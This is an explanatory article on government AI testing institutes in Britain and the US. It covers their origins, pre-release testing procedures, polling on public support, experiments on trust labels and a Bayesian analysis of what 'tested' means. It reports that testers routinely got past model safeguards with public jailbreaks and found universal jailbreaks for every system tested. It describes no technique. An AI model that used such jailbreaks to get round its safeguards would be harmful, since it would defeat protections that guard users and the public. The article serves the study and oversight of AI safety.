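# Government AI testing institutes and public trust: when does testing earn reassurance?

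## What do government AI testing institutes do, and what do they say a test means?

Government artificial intelligence (AI) testing institutes evaluate advanced AI models, often before their general release. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on dangers such as AI-assisted hacking or weapons-making. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Department of Commerce that has had three names since 2023. Neither can block a release. Companies give them access voluntarily, and much of what the testers find stays confidential. Ministers and companies still cite the testing as a reason to trust the models, while critics say it mainly lends official approval to releases the public cannot check.

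### Origins and names

Britain's institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that began work in April 2023, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. It opened as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Ministers said the state should test because most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify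 the results, and because only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security.

The AI Security Institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. The OECD says the institute's mandate now also covers AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. By mid-2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

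The American institute dates from the same week as the British one. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and made it responsible for standards on the safety, security and testing of AI models (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Vice President Kamala Harris described its purpose in terms closer to consumer protection, promising "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*.

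That language did not outlast the Biden administration. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The department said CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government and would test for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The first focus area NIST (2026) listed for CAISI in March of that year was the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.

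In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and no permanent leader.

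Other governments followed Britain's example. The OECD names Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, and Australia also has an AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, UK AISI's director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that an international network included ten such bodies. That network has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

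### A pre-release test, step by step

In pre-release testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its general release. Two joint British and American tests from late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, show the procedure in detail. Both models are long out of date, but the 2026 agreements are based on the same exchange, in which the government gets early access to the model and the company gets early findings.

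| Step | Who decides | Who sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Company and institute | The public, if they announce it |
| Version of the model | Company, at the institute's request | Company and institute |
| Risk areas and tests | Institute | Institute; the company learns part of the method |
| Report of findings | Institute | Company and parts of government |
| Fixes | Company | Company, and the institute if it tests again |
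| Release | Company | Everyone |
| Publication of results | Institute, within limits of secrecy | Everyone, for the part it publishes |

Before a test, a company signs a voluntary access agreement, a contract or memorandum that lets an institute test its models. No law requires the company to sign. The American institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had renegotiated the two agreements and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft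 and xAI.

A company can also decline a particular test. In September 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners without first giving UK AISI access, though it had given access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

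Testers often receive a different model from the one the public will use. Companies build in safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, but a model that refuses to explain a cyberattack might still be able to carry one out, and a determined attacker might find a way past the refusal. Testers therefore want to see what the model can do without its safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the AI Security Institute changed its name in 2025, the institute's staff asked for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version meant for release. They also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further themselves. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

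Testing a model before release can overstate or understate what the public version will do. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the version of o1 they tested did not have all the protections planned for the public version, so it may have been more willing to help with harmful tasks. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

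Each institute chooses which risks to test for. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. UK AISI's current list is longer and includes how reliably models behave as intended, whether people could still control a model that did not, and how AI might influence people's views. CAISI tests only for national security risks. Neither list amounts to a general product inspection.

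The methods include automated question sets; agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of steps with software tools; and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour or break the safeguards. In human uplift studies, researchers measure whether people with AI help do better at a potentially harmful task than people without it. UK AISI described a tiered system in its first year. Quick automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results led to manual work, and the most serious cases could take several more weeks. Staff wrote their methods and outlined their report before the model arrived, because its release date might be close.

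The testers first ran o1 on a practice set of tasks, looked for technical faults that might hold it back, and adjusted their prompts and software. Then they ran the full set, fixed what they could of the remaining faults, and ran it again. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. It solved 45% of them at least once, while the best of the older models tested solved 35%. In the British team's own set, o1 solved 79% of the tasks at the easier of two levels, and the best comparison model solved 90%. These scores measure relative ability, and nobody had set a score above which o1 would have been too dangerous to release.

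The institutes gave their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before each release. Others in government may also see the findings. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency reviewed records of o1's attempts, and CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. The company then decides how to respond. It can strengthen safeguards against an attack the testers found, and both institutes count such voluntary improvements among the main benefits of their work.

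The Claude test shows how little a finding obliges a company to do. The American team got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs written for that purpose. The British team found it could do so "routinely". NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that this matched earlier research on other AI systems, and that safeguards of this kind are not a company's only defence against misuse. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. The institutes did not report whether it changed anything in response.

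**Publication.** When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the company's tests and safeguards and may mention the government's testing. The institute may also publish its own account. Both institutes did so for Claude four weeks after the release, but UK AISI withheld its biology results. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said in a statement of its approach that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. It also said that it kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

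The institutes depend on the companies, which gives them another reason to be discreet. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examined what the two institutes could safely share with their foreign counterparts. She listed pre-release results among the material to withhold until the model is released, and argued that even then a detailed disclosure could damage relations with the developer. A company that lost confidence in an institute could stop sharing information unless the law required it to. UK AISI still publishes evaluations of named models. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and stopped publishing its reports later that year.

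### What the institutes say a result means

UK AISI has refused from the beginning to certify models. Ministers wrote in the founding document that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not aim "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. They also conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or show that its safeguards work. Three months later the institute repeated the refusal, called itself a "secondary check", and gave companies its feedback without any warranty of accuracy.

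The scientific reason, staff wrote in *Early lessons*, was that the field was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. They could not be sure of drawing out everything a model could do, since users keep finding better techniques after a release. They were also still working out which results should count as dangerous. Ilott and Leung were blunter when writing for a general audience. They said the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and added, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model."

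US AISI took the same position when it tested o1 with UK AISI. The two institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". This fell well short of the vice president's promise a year earlier to test the safety of models for public use. In 2026, CAISI offered something narrower still, a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and voluntary improvements by the companies.

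The UK's AI Security Institute now says that it tests leading systems before and after launch, supports companies' "safety-related decisions" and informs governments "so they can keep the public safe". This description has no disclaimer about certification, but it doesn't reverse the institute's earlier position, and nothing suggests that the institute has begun to certify models. A member of the public who reads only this description will learn that the government tests AI to keep people safe, but won't learn that a system can be tested without being shown to be safe.

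In *Early lessons*, UK AISI staff ruled out certification but also wrote that outside evaluations "often have legitimacy through their independence" and that this supports public confidence. So the institute declines to vouch for any model but expects its involvement to make people more confident. These positions are compatible only if that confidence depends on what the tests found.

### Reassurance, trust and legitimacy

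Reassurance here means a rise in people's confidence that a model or release is safe enough. Their confidence can rise whether or not the model is safe.

Trust and trustworthiness differ in a similar way. Trust is an attitude people take towards a person or body, while trustworthiness is that person or body's own competence, honesty and reliability. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work that simply increasing trust is a poor goal, because people who trust the untrustworthy get hurt. She thought the aim should be well-placed trust, which requires evidence people can assess. Publishing a mass of material does not help people who cannot understand or check it.

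Few people can judge a hacking evaluation for themselves, but O'Neill's standard can still be met if someone they have good reason to trust is able to check it. Earned reassurance rests on evidence that can be checked in this way. A testing institute could do the checking, provided that people have grounds to think it competent, honest and free to report what it finds. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that putting UK AISI on a statutory footing, as the government then planned, would be a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work, thereby admitting that it did not yet have enough of either.

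Legitimacy is a separate concept, which the sociologist Mark Suchman defined in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) as a generalised perception that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms and beliefs. It therefore depends on how an audience sees the organisation. Suchman pointed out that an organisation can depart a long way from accepted norms and remain legitimate because nobody notices.

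People may see an institute itself as legitimate, accepting that a government should test powerful AI and that this institute is a proper body to do it. An institute can also lend legitimacy to a release, when people accept a company's decision to launch a model because the institute was involved. This can happen without the institute's consent and even when the results are unfavourable. For example, someone who heard only that two governments had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release might well have thought better of the release, but might have thought worse of it after reading that both teams had got past the model's safeguards.

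## What does the public want from government testing, and does testing make people trust AI?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that someone should test advanced AI before its release, but this doesn't mean that testing will make them trust a model more. People may want testing because they distrust AI, and they may still distrust it afterwards. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, found a similar gap between support for oversight and trust in regulators among 1,546 Dutch adults. About 85% thought oversight of schools was important, but only 70% trusted the education inspectorate to do its job well. For the financial markets and their regulator, the figures were 81% and 63%.

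Opinion polls can measure support for testing. To learn whether testing raises trust, researchers must tell a randomly chosen group about a test, tell another group nothing, and compare how much each group trusts the model. Pollsters have often asked about testing, and several teams have run experiments on certificates for AI systems. But no published experiment appears to have measured how people's trust changes when they hear that a real government institute has tested a model.

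### Support for testing

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, asked a nationally representative sample of American adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% each company. People could evidently name more than one tester, since the figures add up to more than 100%. A body like CAISI doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories, because its staff are experts who are independent of the companies but work for the government.

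Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the highest support. The polling company sponsored the survey itself and questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Of these, 89% would require AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% would require an independent review before such a system came into use. Publication had the most support among people aged 65 and over, 63% of whom were strongly in favour, compared with 47% of adults under 30.

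These figures probably overstate how settled opinion is. The four possible answers ran from strong support to strong opposition and account for everyone, leaving no room for people with no view. When other pollsters allowed "not sure" on similar questions, between 8% and 20% of people chose it. Verasight's question was about companies publishing their own results, not a government institute publishing its findings.

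Public support for government oversight of advanced AI varies with the wording of the question. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked about oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| What voters considered | In favour | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
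|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety standards, rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill making companies run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| More active government review, rather than a focus on rapid development | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, rather than mostly company testing | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required government review, rather than voluntary | 65% | 22% | 14% |
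| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Safety standards led by government, rather than by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Tests by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The most popular option, at 78%, does not mention testing, and the least popular is the closest to what CAISI was doing. The full questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question began by describing how the federal government had been working with major AI companies so that government experts could test models before release. It then gave an argument on each side, including that critics feared too much government influence over private companies and slower American development.

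Party differences suggest one reason for the low figure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support required review (70% to 62%) and review like that for new drugs (76% to 64%), but less likely to support the national security tests (56% to 65%). Some Democrats may support government review but distrust a programme run by the Trump administration, or may think voluntary tests are too weak. The pollsters did not ask people why they held their views.

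The same survey included a question about CAISI by name. After reading a short description of its work and an argument for and against, 64% of respondents supported putting the centre on a permanent legal footing, 17% opposed it and 20% were not sure. Among independents, 29% were not sure.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also campaigns for regulation, commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported federal tests of advanced AI for national security risks before release. That was 12 points higher than support for a similar idea among Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey a month later. ARI's question described the tests as a plan President Trump was considering and offered no argument against them. The samples also differed, so we can't tell how much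 of the gap came from the wording.

Some of ARI's other questions gave respondents little chance to disagree. In one, 50% chose a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines, and 41% chose compulsory government approval before release. Anyone who wanted something weaker could only answer "neither".

The sponsors' interests are a reason to discount the exact percentages, but they don't explain the general result, since Gallup and Verasight also found clear majorities for testing by someone other than the company.

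The polls also show that people want more than the existing institutes can provide. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred required review to voluntary review, the current US arrangement, by almost three to one. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less sure, with 50% for required review. Verasight found that 80% of adults would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Of the Republicans ARI polled, 81% would let it delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI had any such power. Someone who hears that the government has tested a model may therefore imagine a stronger check than took place.

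### Whom people would trust to do it

Fewer people have an opinion on who should judge a model's safety than on whether anyone should. Verasight asked adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. Most (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Those who had one favored the government by about two to one, but only 30% of all adults chose it, compared with 14% for Anthropic.

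Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, also found firm support for oversight but uncertainty about the overseer. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a nationally representative panel run by their employer, the research organisation RAND. When they asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, 48% gave the highest score, 10, and 78% gave 6 or more.

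The researchers asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked another answer, more than half chose a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. The US government and private firms each had moderate support. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose international partnerships. With each extra point on the ten-point scale, the odds of choosing an international partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, compared with about 12% for the US government. Running an AI system differs from testing one, so these answers are only a rough guide to whom people would want as a tester.

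When asked directly, people tend to say that every option is desirable. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between invented packages whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

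Respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI, picked the one they preferred from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. They did this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either the government or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers combined these features at random, so they could work out how much each one added to a proposal's appeal. A feature that made no difference would appear in the preferred proposal about half the time.

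Safety made the most difference. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each around 3 points. British, German, American and Chinese respondents favoured government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The 2,029 British respondents were among the most strongly in favour of safety and preferred international regulation to national.

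None of the proposals mentioned testing, and none named independent experts as the authority. Still, the results suggest that the word "government" does little by itself to make oversight attractive. This fits Gallup's finding that more people wanted independent experts to do the testing than wanted the government to do it.

Support for regulation is also a poor guide to trust in the regulator. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) did find one in an American survey from 2023. People with more trust in government were more likely to favour measures such as slowing down AI development or banning some systems, while people with more trust in AI companies were less likely to. The two teams asked different questions in different years, which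 may explain the disagreement. Both results are correlations, but the second suggests that people often want controls on an industry because they don't trust it, so strong support for testing may be a sign of low trust in AI.

Trust has both risen and fallen since the institutes opened. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the latest year. These changes don't show what effect testing had, because worries about jobs also grew that year, many people may never have heard of the tests, and trust might have fallen further without them.

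### What happens when people see a certificate

Experiments on certification labels come closest to measuring the effect of testing itself. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. They used a real label developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Organisations earn it by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

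The researchers described six uses of AI. Three, such as medical diagnosis, had serious consequences for the person concerned, and three, such as music recommendations, were minor. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the AI in both kinds of case, but more so in the serious ones. The interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. They thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but it did less to ease worries about how well the AI worked.

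de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with a similar label. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an invented AI system called MyJob to assess applicants. Half of them saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. Their belief in the system's competence was 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of people who saw no label. Their sense that it meant well was 0.84 points higher, and their intention to use such systems 1.10 points higher.

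The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Belief in MyJob's competence rose by 2.06 points with the plain label and by 2.63 with the detailed one. The first two experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages, and most participants were young people living in Germany. The third experiment used a sample of 846 people chosen to represent the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised their belief in MyJob's competence by only about 0.8 points, less than a third of its effect in the second experiment. The British result is a better guide to how a label would affect the general public, and the effect is still substantial.

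All of this trust came from the label, because MyJob did not exist and participants' only evidence of its quality was a statement that experts had checked it. The added trust would be deserved if the checks behind a real label were thorough, but a careless issuer could presumably produce the same increase.

The British participants who had seen a label on one system had less faith in the competence of a second system that lacked it. If government testing affected people in the same way, a company that withheld a model from an institute, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, would lose some trust among people who heard about it. That would give companies a reason to cooperate even if no law required it.

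Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants said they most wanted verification of the AI system, although verification seals were the kind they understood least.

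Earlier research on labels has also had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites some experiments in which labels had no effect and others in which seals on shopping websites raised trust. It also describes a "trust tipping point", the idea that a label can increase trust when people start out with little of it. If that is right, labels could raise trust in AI, since 60% of Americans in Gallup's 2025 survey distrusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions.

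The results may be easier to reconcile if people's reactions depend heavily on who issues the assurance. De Almeida and colleagues told their British participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label, using a panel of experts and criteria proposed by advisers to the European Commission. Few people would have had a reason to dislike such a body. More people may have a reason to dislike a government office, particularly in the United States, where 94% of the Democrats and 17% of the Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey disapproved of the president. The same announcement from CAISI might reassure only one party's voters.

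Certificates may also make people less careful. OwnYourAI, a website that summarises AI research for businesses, reports an experiment in which people who had not yet used a system trusted it more if it was certified (an average score of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). This account is second-hand and the differences are small, but most of the other studies did not measure whether certification reduced vigilance.

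Two differences make it hard to apply these experiments to the government institutes. A certificate means that a product has passed, whereas UK AISI and its American counterpart have said that their tests do not show a model to be safe. An accurate label would say that the government had tested the model but does not vouch for it, and the label experiments did not try one like that. The risks also differ. A job applicant wants to know whether the AI will treat her fairly, but the institutes mostly test whether somebody else could use a model to attack a computer network or make a weapon. Those results may have little to do with whether she would rely on the model herself.

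### Whether openness raises trust in the tester

If the effect of a seal depends on who issues it, it matters whether an institute can earn trust by being open about its work. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a public administration researcher at Utrecht University, has run several experiments on whether openness earns trust for other public bodies.

The 2019 Dutch study of 1,546 adults covered three regulators, which oversee financial markets, schools and health care. Everyone read a short description of one regulator, and a control group read nothing more. The others also read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and imposed a penalty a year later. Some of them read only the decision, while others also read how the regulator had reached it, why, or both. Senior inspectors from the three regulators had corrected the stories to make them realistic.

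Overall, people who learned about the decisions trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust (a partial eta squared of 0.020). It was statistically significant for the education and health inspectorates but not for the financial regulator. Also telling people the reasons or the procedure made no difference overall, although the reasons did increase trust in the education inspectorate.

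Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that openness may raise trust less in an abstract and technical field such as finance. The financial regulator was also the least familiar of the three. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did, compared with 54% for the health inspectorate and 59% for the education inspectorate. An AI testing institute is probably more like the financial regulator in both respects. Unlike all three Dutch regulators, it also has no penalty to report. Participants generally approved more of the penalty than of the second chance, so some of the extra trust may have come from seeing a regulator act.

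A larger Dutch experiment, reported in *Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2024), looked at trust in the industry, which is closer to the question of whether government testing makes people trust AI. It covered 5,303 people and 12 ways of presenting a regulator's disclosures about consumer rights, health care safety and nuclear plant safety. The disclosures generally increased trust in the regulated sector, but the effect was again small, and it varied with the field and with how the regulator presented the information. For AI, it is encouraging that publishing information about an industry did not generally undermine trust in it.

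Knowing that information is available seems to do less for people's trust in government than receiving it. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin ran two survey experiments on people's awareness of their rights under the US Freedom of Information Act. They found that awareness had either no relation to trust in government agencies or a slightly negative one. Earlier experiments they review found that openness could make a decision seem less legitimate, especially when the subject was controversial.

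A fall in trust is sometimes the right response to testing. If an institute reports that its testers easily got past a model's safeguards, a reader who becomes less confident in the model has understood the report. Most of these studies measured whether trust went up or down. To find out whether reassurance is earned, researchers would also have to measure whether trust rises when test results are good and falls when they are bad.

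### An experiment on a real institute

A survey experiment could do this for UK AISI. Researchers would randomly assign people to six groups. Every group would get the same description of a new AI model, followed by information about testing that differed between groups.

| Group | What people read about testing |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The company tested the model |
| 3 | UK AISI tested the model before release |
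| 4 | As group 3, with a statement that the institute does not certify models as safe |
| 5 | As group 3, with the finding that testers struggled to get past the safeguards |
| 6 | As group 3, with the finding that testers got past the safeguards routinely |

Everyone would then say how safe they thought the model was, whether the company should release it and whether they would use it. They would also say what they thought the test had established, because some might mistake a test for an approval. Before the experiment, the researchers would ask how much people trusted the government and the institute, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that their results depended on trust in the issuer. The researchers would need to present the model as hypothetical, because the findings given to groups 5 and 6 could not both be true of a real one.

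Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of merely mentioning a government test. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether the institute adds anything to the company's own assurance, and group 4 would show whether the disclaimer changes people's minds. The most informative comparison is between groups 5 and 6. If both trusted the model equally, the institute's name would be reassuring people regardless of what its testers had found. If group 3 trusted the model as much as group 5, people would be treating an unreported result as a good one.

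The effects could well be small, so the groups would have to be large. Researchers need about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, that is 392 people per group, or about 2,350 in all. Repeating the experiment in the United States, with the American centre in place of UK AISI, would double the total to around 4,700, a third as many people as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

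## When is "tested by the government" evidence that a model is safe?

The proposed experiment would measure how much more confident people become in a model's safety when they hear that UK AISI has tested it. How much their confidence should rise depends on how often they would hear the same news about an unsafe model. If an institute tests every major model and companies release nearly all of them, "the government tested it" is true of both safe and unsafe models, so hearing it should barely change people's confidence. A report that testers searched hard for dangerous abilities and found none is better evidence, because testers could rarely write that about a dangerous model.

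### How far a test should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks a model has a 90% chance of being safe puts the odds at 9 to 1. When she hears some news, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the news is if the model is safe than if it is not:

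posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are her odds before the news, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged. The economist Paul Milgrom called such news "neutral" and showed, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), that news is neutral exactly when it is equally likely whatever the truth is.

The numbers in the table below are invented, and each model is either safe or unsafe, although real risks come in degrees. The reader starts out 90% confident that a model is safe. After testing, companies release all of the safe models and 95% of the unsafe ones. When testers report a result, they wrongly flag 5% of safe models and catch either 60% or 10% of unsafe ones.

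| What the reader hears | Chance of hearing it if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Her new confidence that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tested, then released" | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 90.5% |
| Clean result from a test that catches 60% of unsafe models | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 95.5% |
| Clean result from a test that catches 10% | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 90.5% |
| Warning from the test that catches 60% | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 42.9% |

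In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 900 are safe. Companies release 995 of them, including 95 unsafe ones, so a released model is only slightly more likely to be safe than one picked at random from the whole group. The better test gives a clean result to 855 safe models and 40 unsafe ones. The weaker test gives a clean result to the same 855 safe models but also to 90 unsafe ones, so passing it is no better evidence of safety than being released.

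An announcement that testers "found no serious problems" could describe either test. A reader who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell whether to be 95.5% or 90.5% confident. If she thinks the two tests are equally likely, she should be about 92.9% confident, but she has no particular reason to think that.

The last row of the table matters because a clean result can raise confidence only if a bad one would have lowered it. Across all 1,000 models, the better test would raise the reader's confidence to 95.5% in 895 cases and lower it to 42.9% in the other 105. The average is still 90%, so confidence that rises whatever the testers find is not justified.

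People who had different levels of confidence in a model before a test should still differ after seeing the same result. Someone who gave the model only a 50% chance of being safe should be about 70% confident after a clean result from the better test. Many people have little trust in AI companies, so a good test may leave much of the public unconvinced even if everyone interprets it correctly. Near certainty requires a much better test. To go from 90% to 99% confidence, a reader needs a likelihood ratio of 11, which means that testers who wrongly flag 5% of safe models would have to catch about 91% of unsafe ones.

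This arithmetic leaves out the models that become safer because testers find a weakness and the company repairs it. Suppose that testers catch 60 of the 100 unsafe models and companies fully repair 30 of those. Even if companies then release all 1,000 models, 93% will be safe. "Tested, then released" is stronger evidence of safety where companies reliably act on the findings, or where a government presses them to hold back a model that has done badly. But the reader would need to know that this happens, and she could not learn it from the institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

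### Why a test may catch less than it seems to

Neither institute has published a detection rate like the 60% in the example, and it would be hard to calculate one. Researchers evaluating a medical test can compare its results with what later happened to the patients. There have been far fewer frontier models than patients, and nobody has a settled list of which ones were unsafe.

Testers must also decide which results count as reassuring. In 2024, staff at the AI Security Institute wrote that they wanted to set thresholds, levels of ability that would signal a severe risk, and to define in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them. Without such thresholds, readers could not tell whether o1's hacking scores should worry them.

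Tests can also miss dangers they weren't designed to find. A clean result from CAISI's national security tests would be little evidence of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If half of the unsafe models in the example were unsafe for reasons outside the tests, the better test would catch only 30% of all the unsafe models, and a clean result would raise the reader's confidence to 92.4% instead of 95.5%. The institute's staff found that even within hacking, a model's performance could vary greatly from one kind to another, so a low score on one kind did not show that the model was weak at the others.

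Testers who have a model for only a few days can miss things they would find in a month. The institute's staff described their quickest automated tests as low in accuracy and had little confidence in them as a measure of the most a model could do. They were also unsure how often these tests missed dangers that longer tests would have found. This matters because worrying results in the quick tests prompt the longer ones. Human experts test in more depth, but the staff wrote that the experts usually tried each scenario only once.

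The time available for testing can matter a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt to break a model's safeguards has a 2% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Testers who make 20 attempts have about a 33% chance of breaking through. With 200 attempts, the chance is about 98%. An attacker who can keep trying for months after the release is therefore much more likely to succeed than a tester with a deadline.

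*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of UK AISI's first trends report, says that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The increase is a good sign for the safeguards, but it also means that testers now have to search for longer before failing to find a jailbreak is strong evidence that the model lacks one. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, so readers would be wrong to take "tested" to mean "passed" for any of them.

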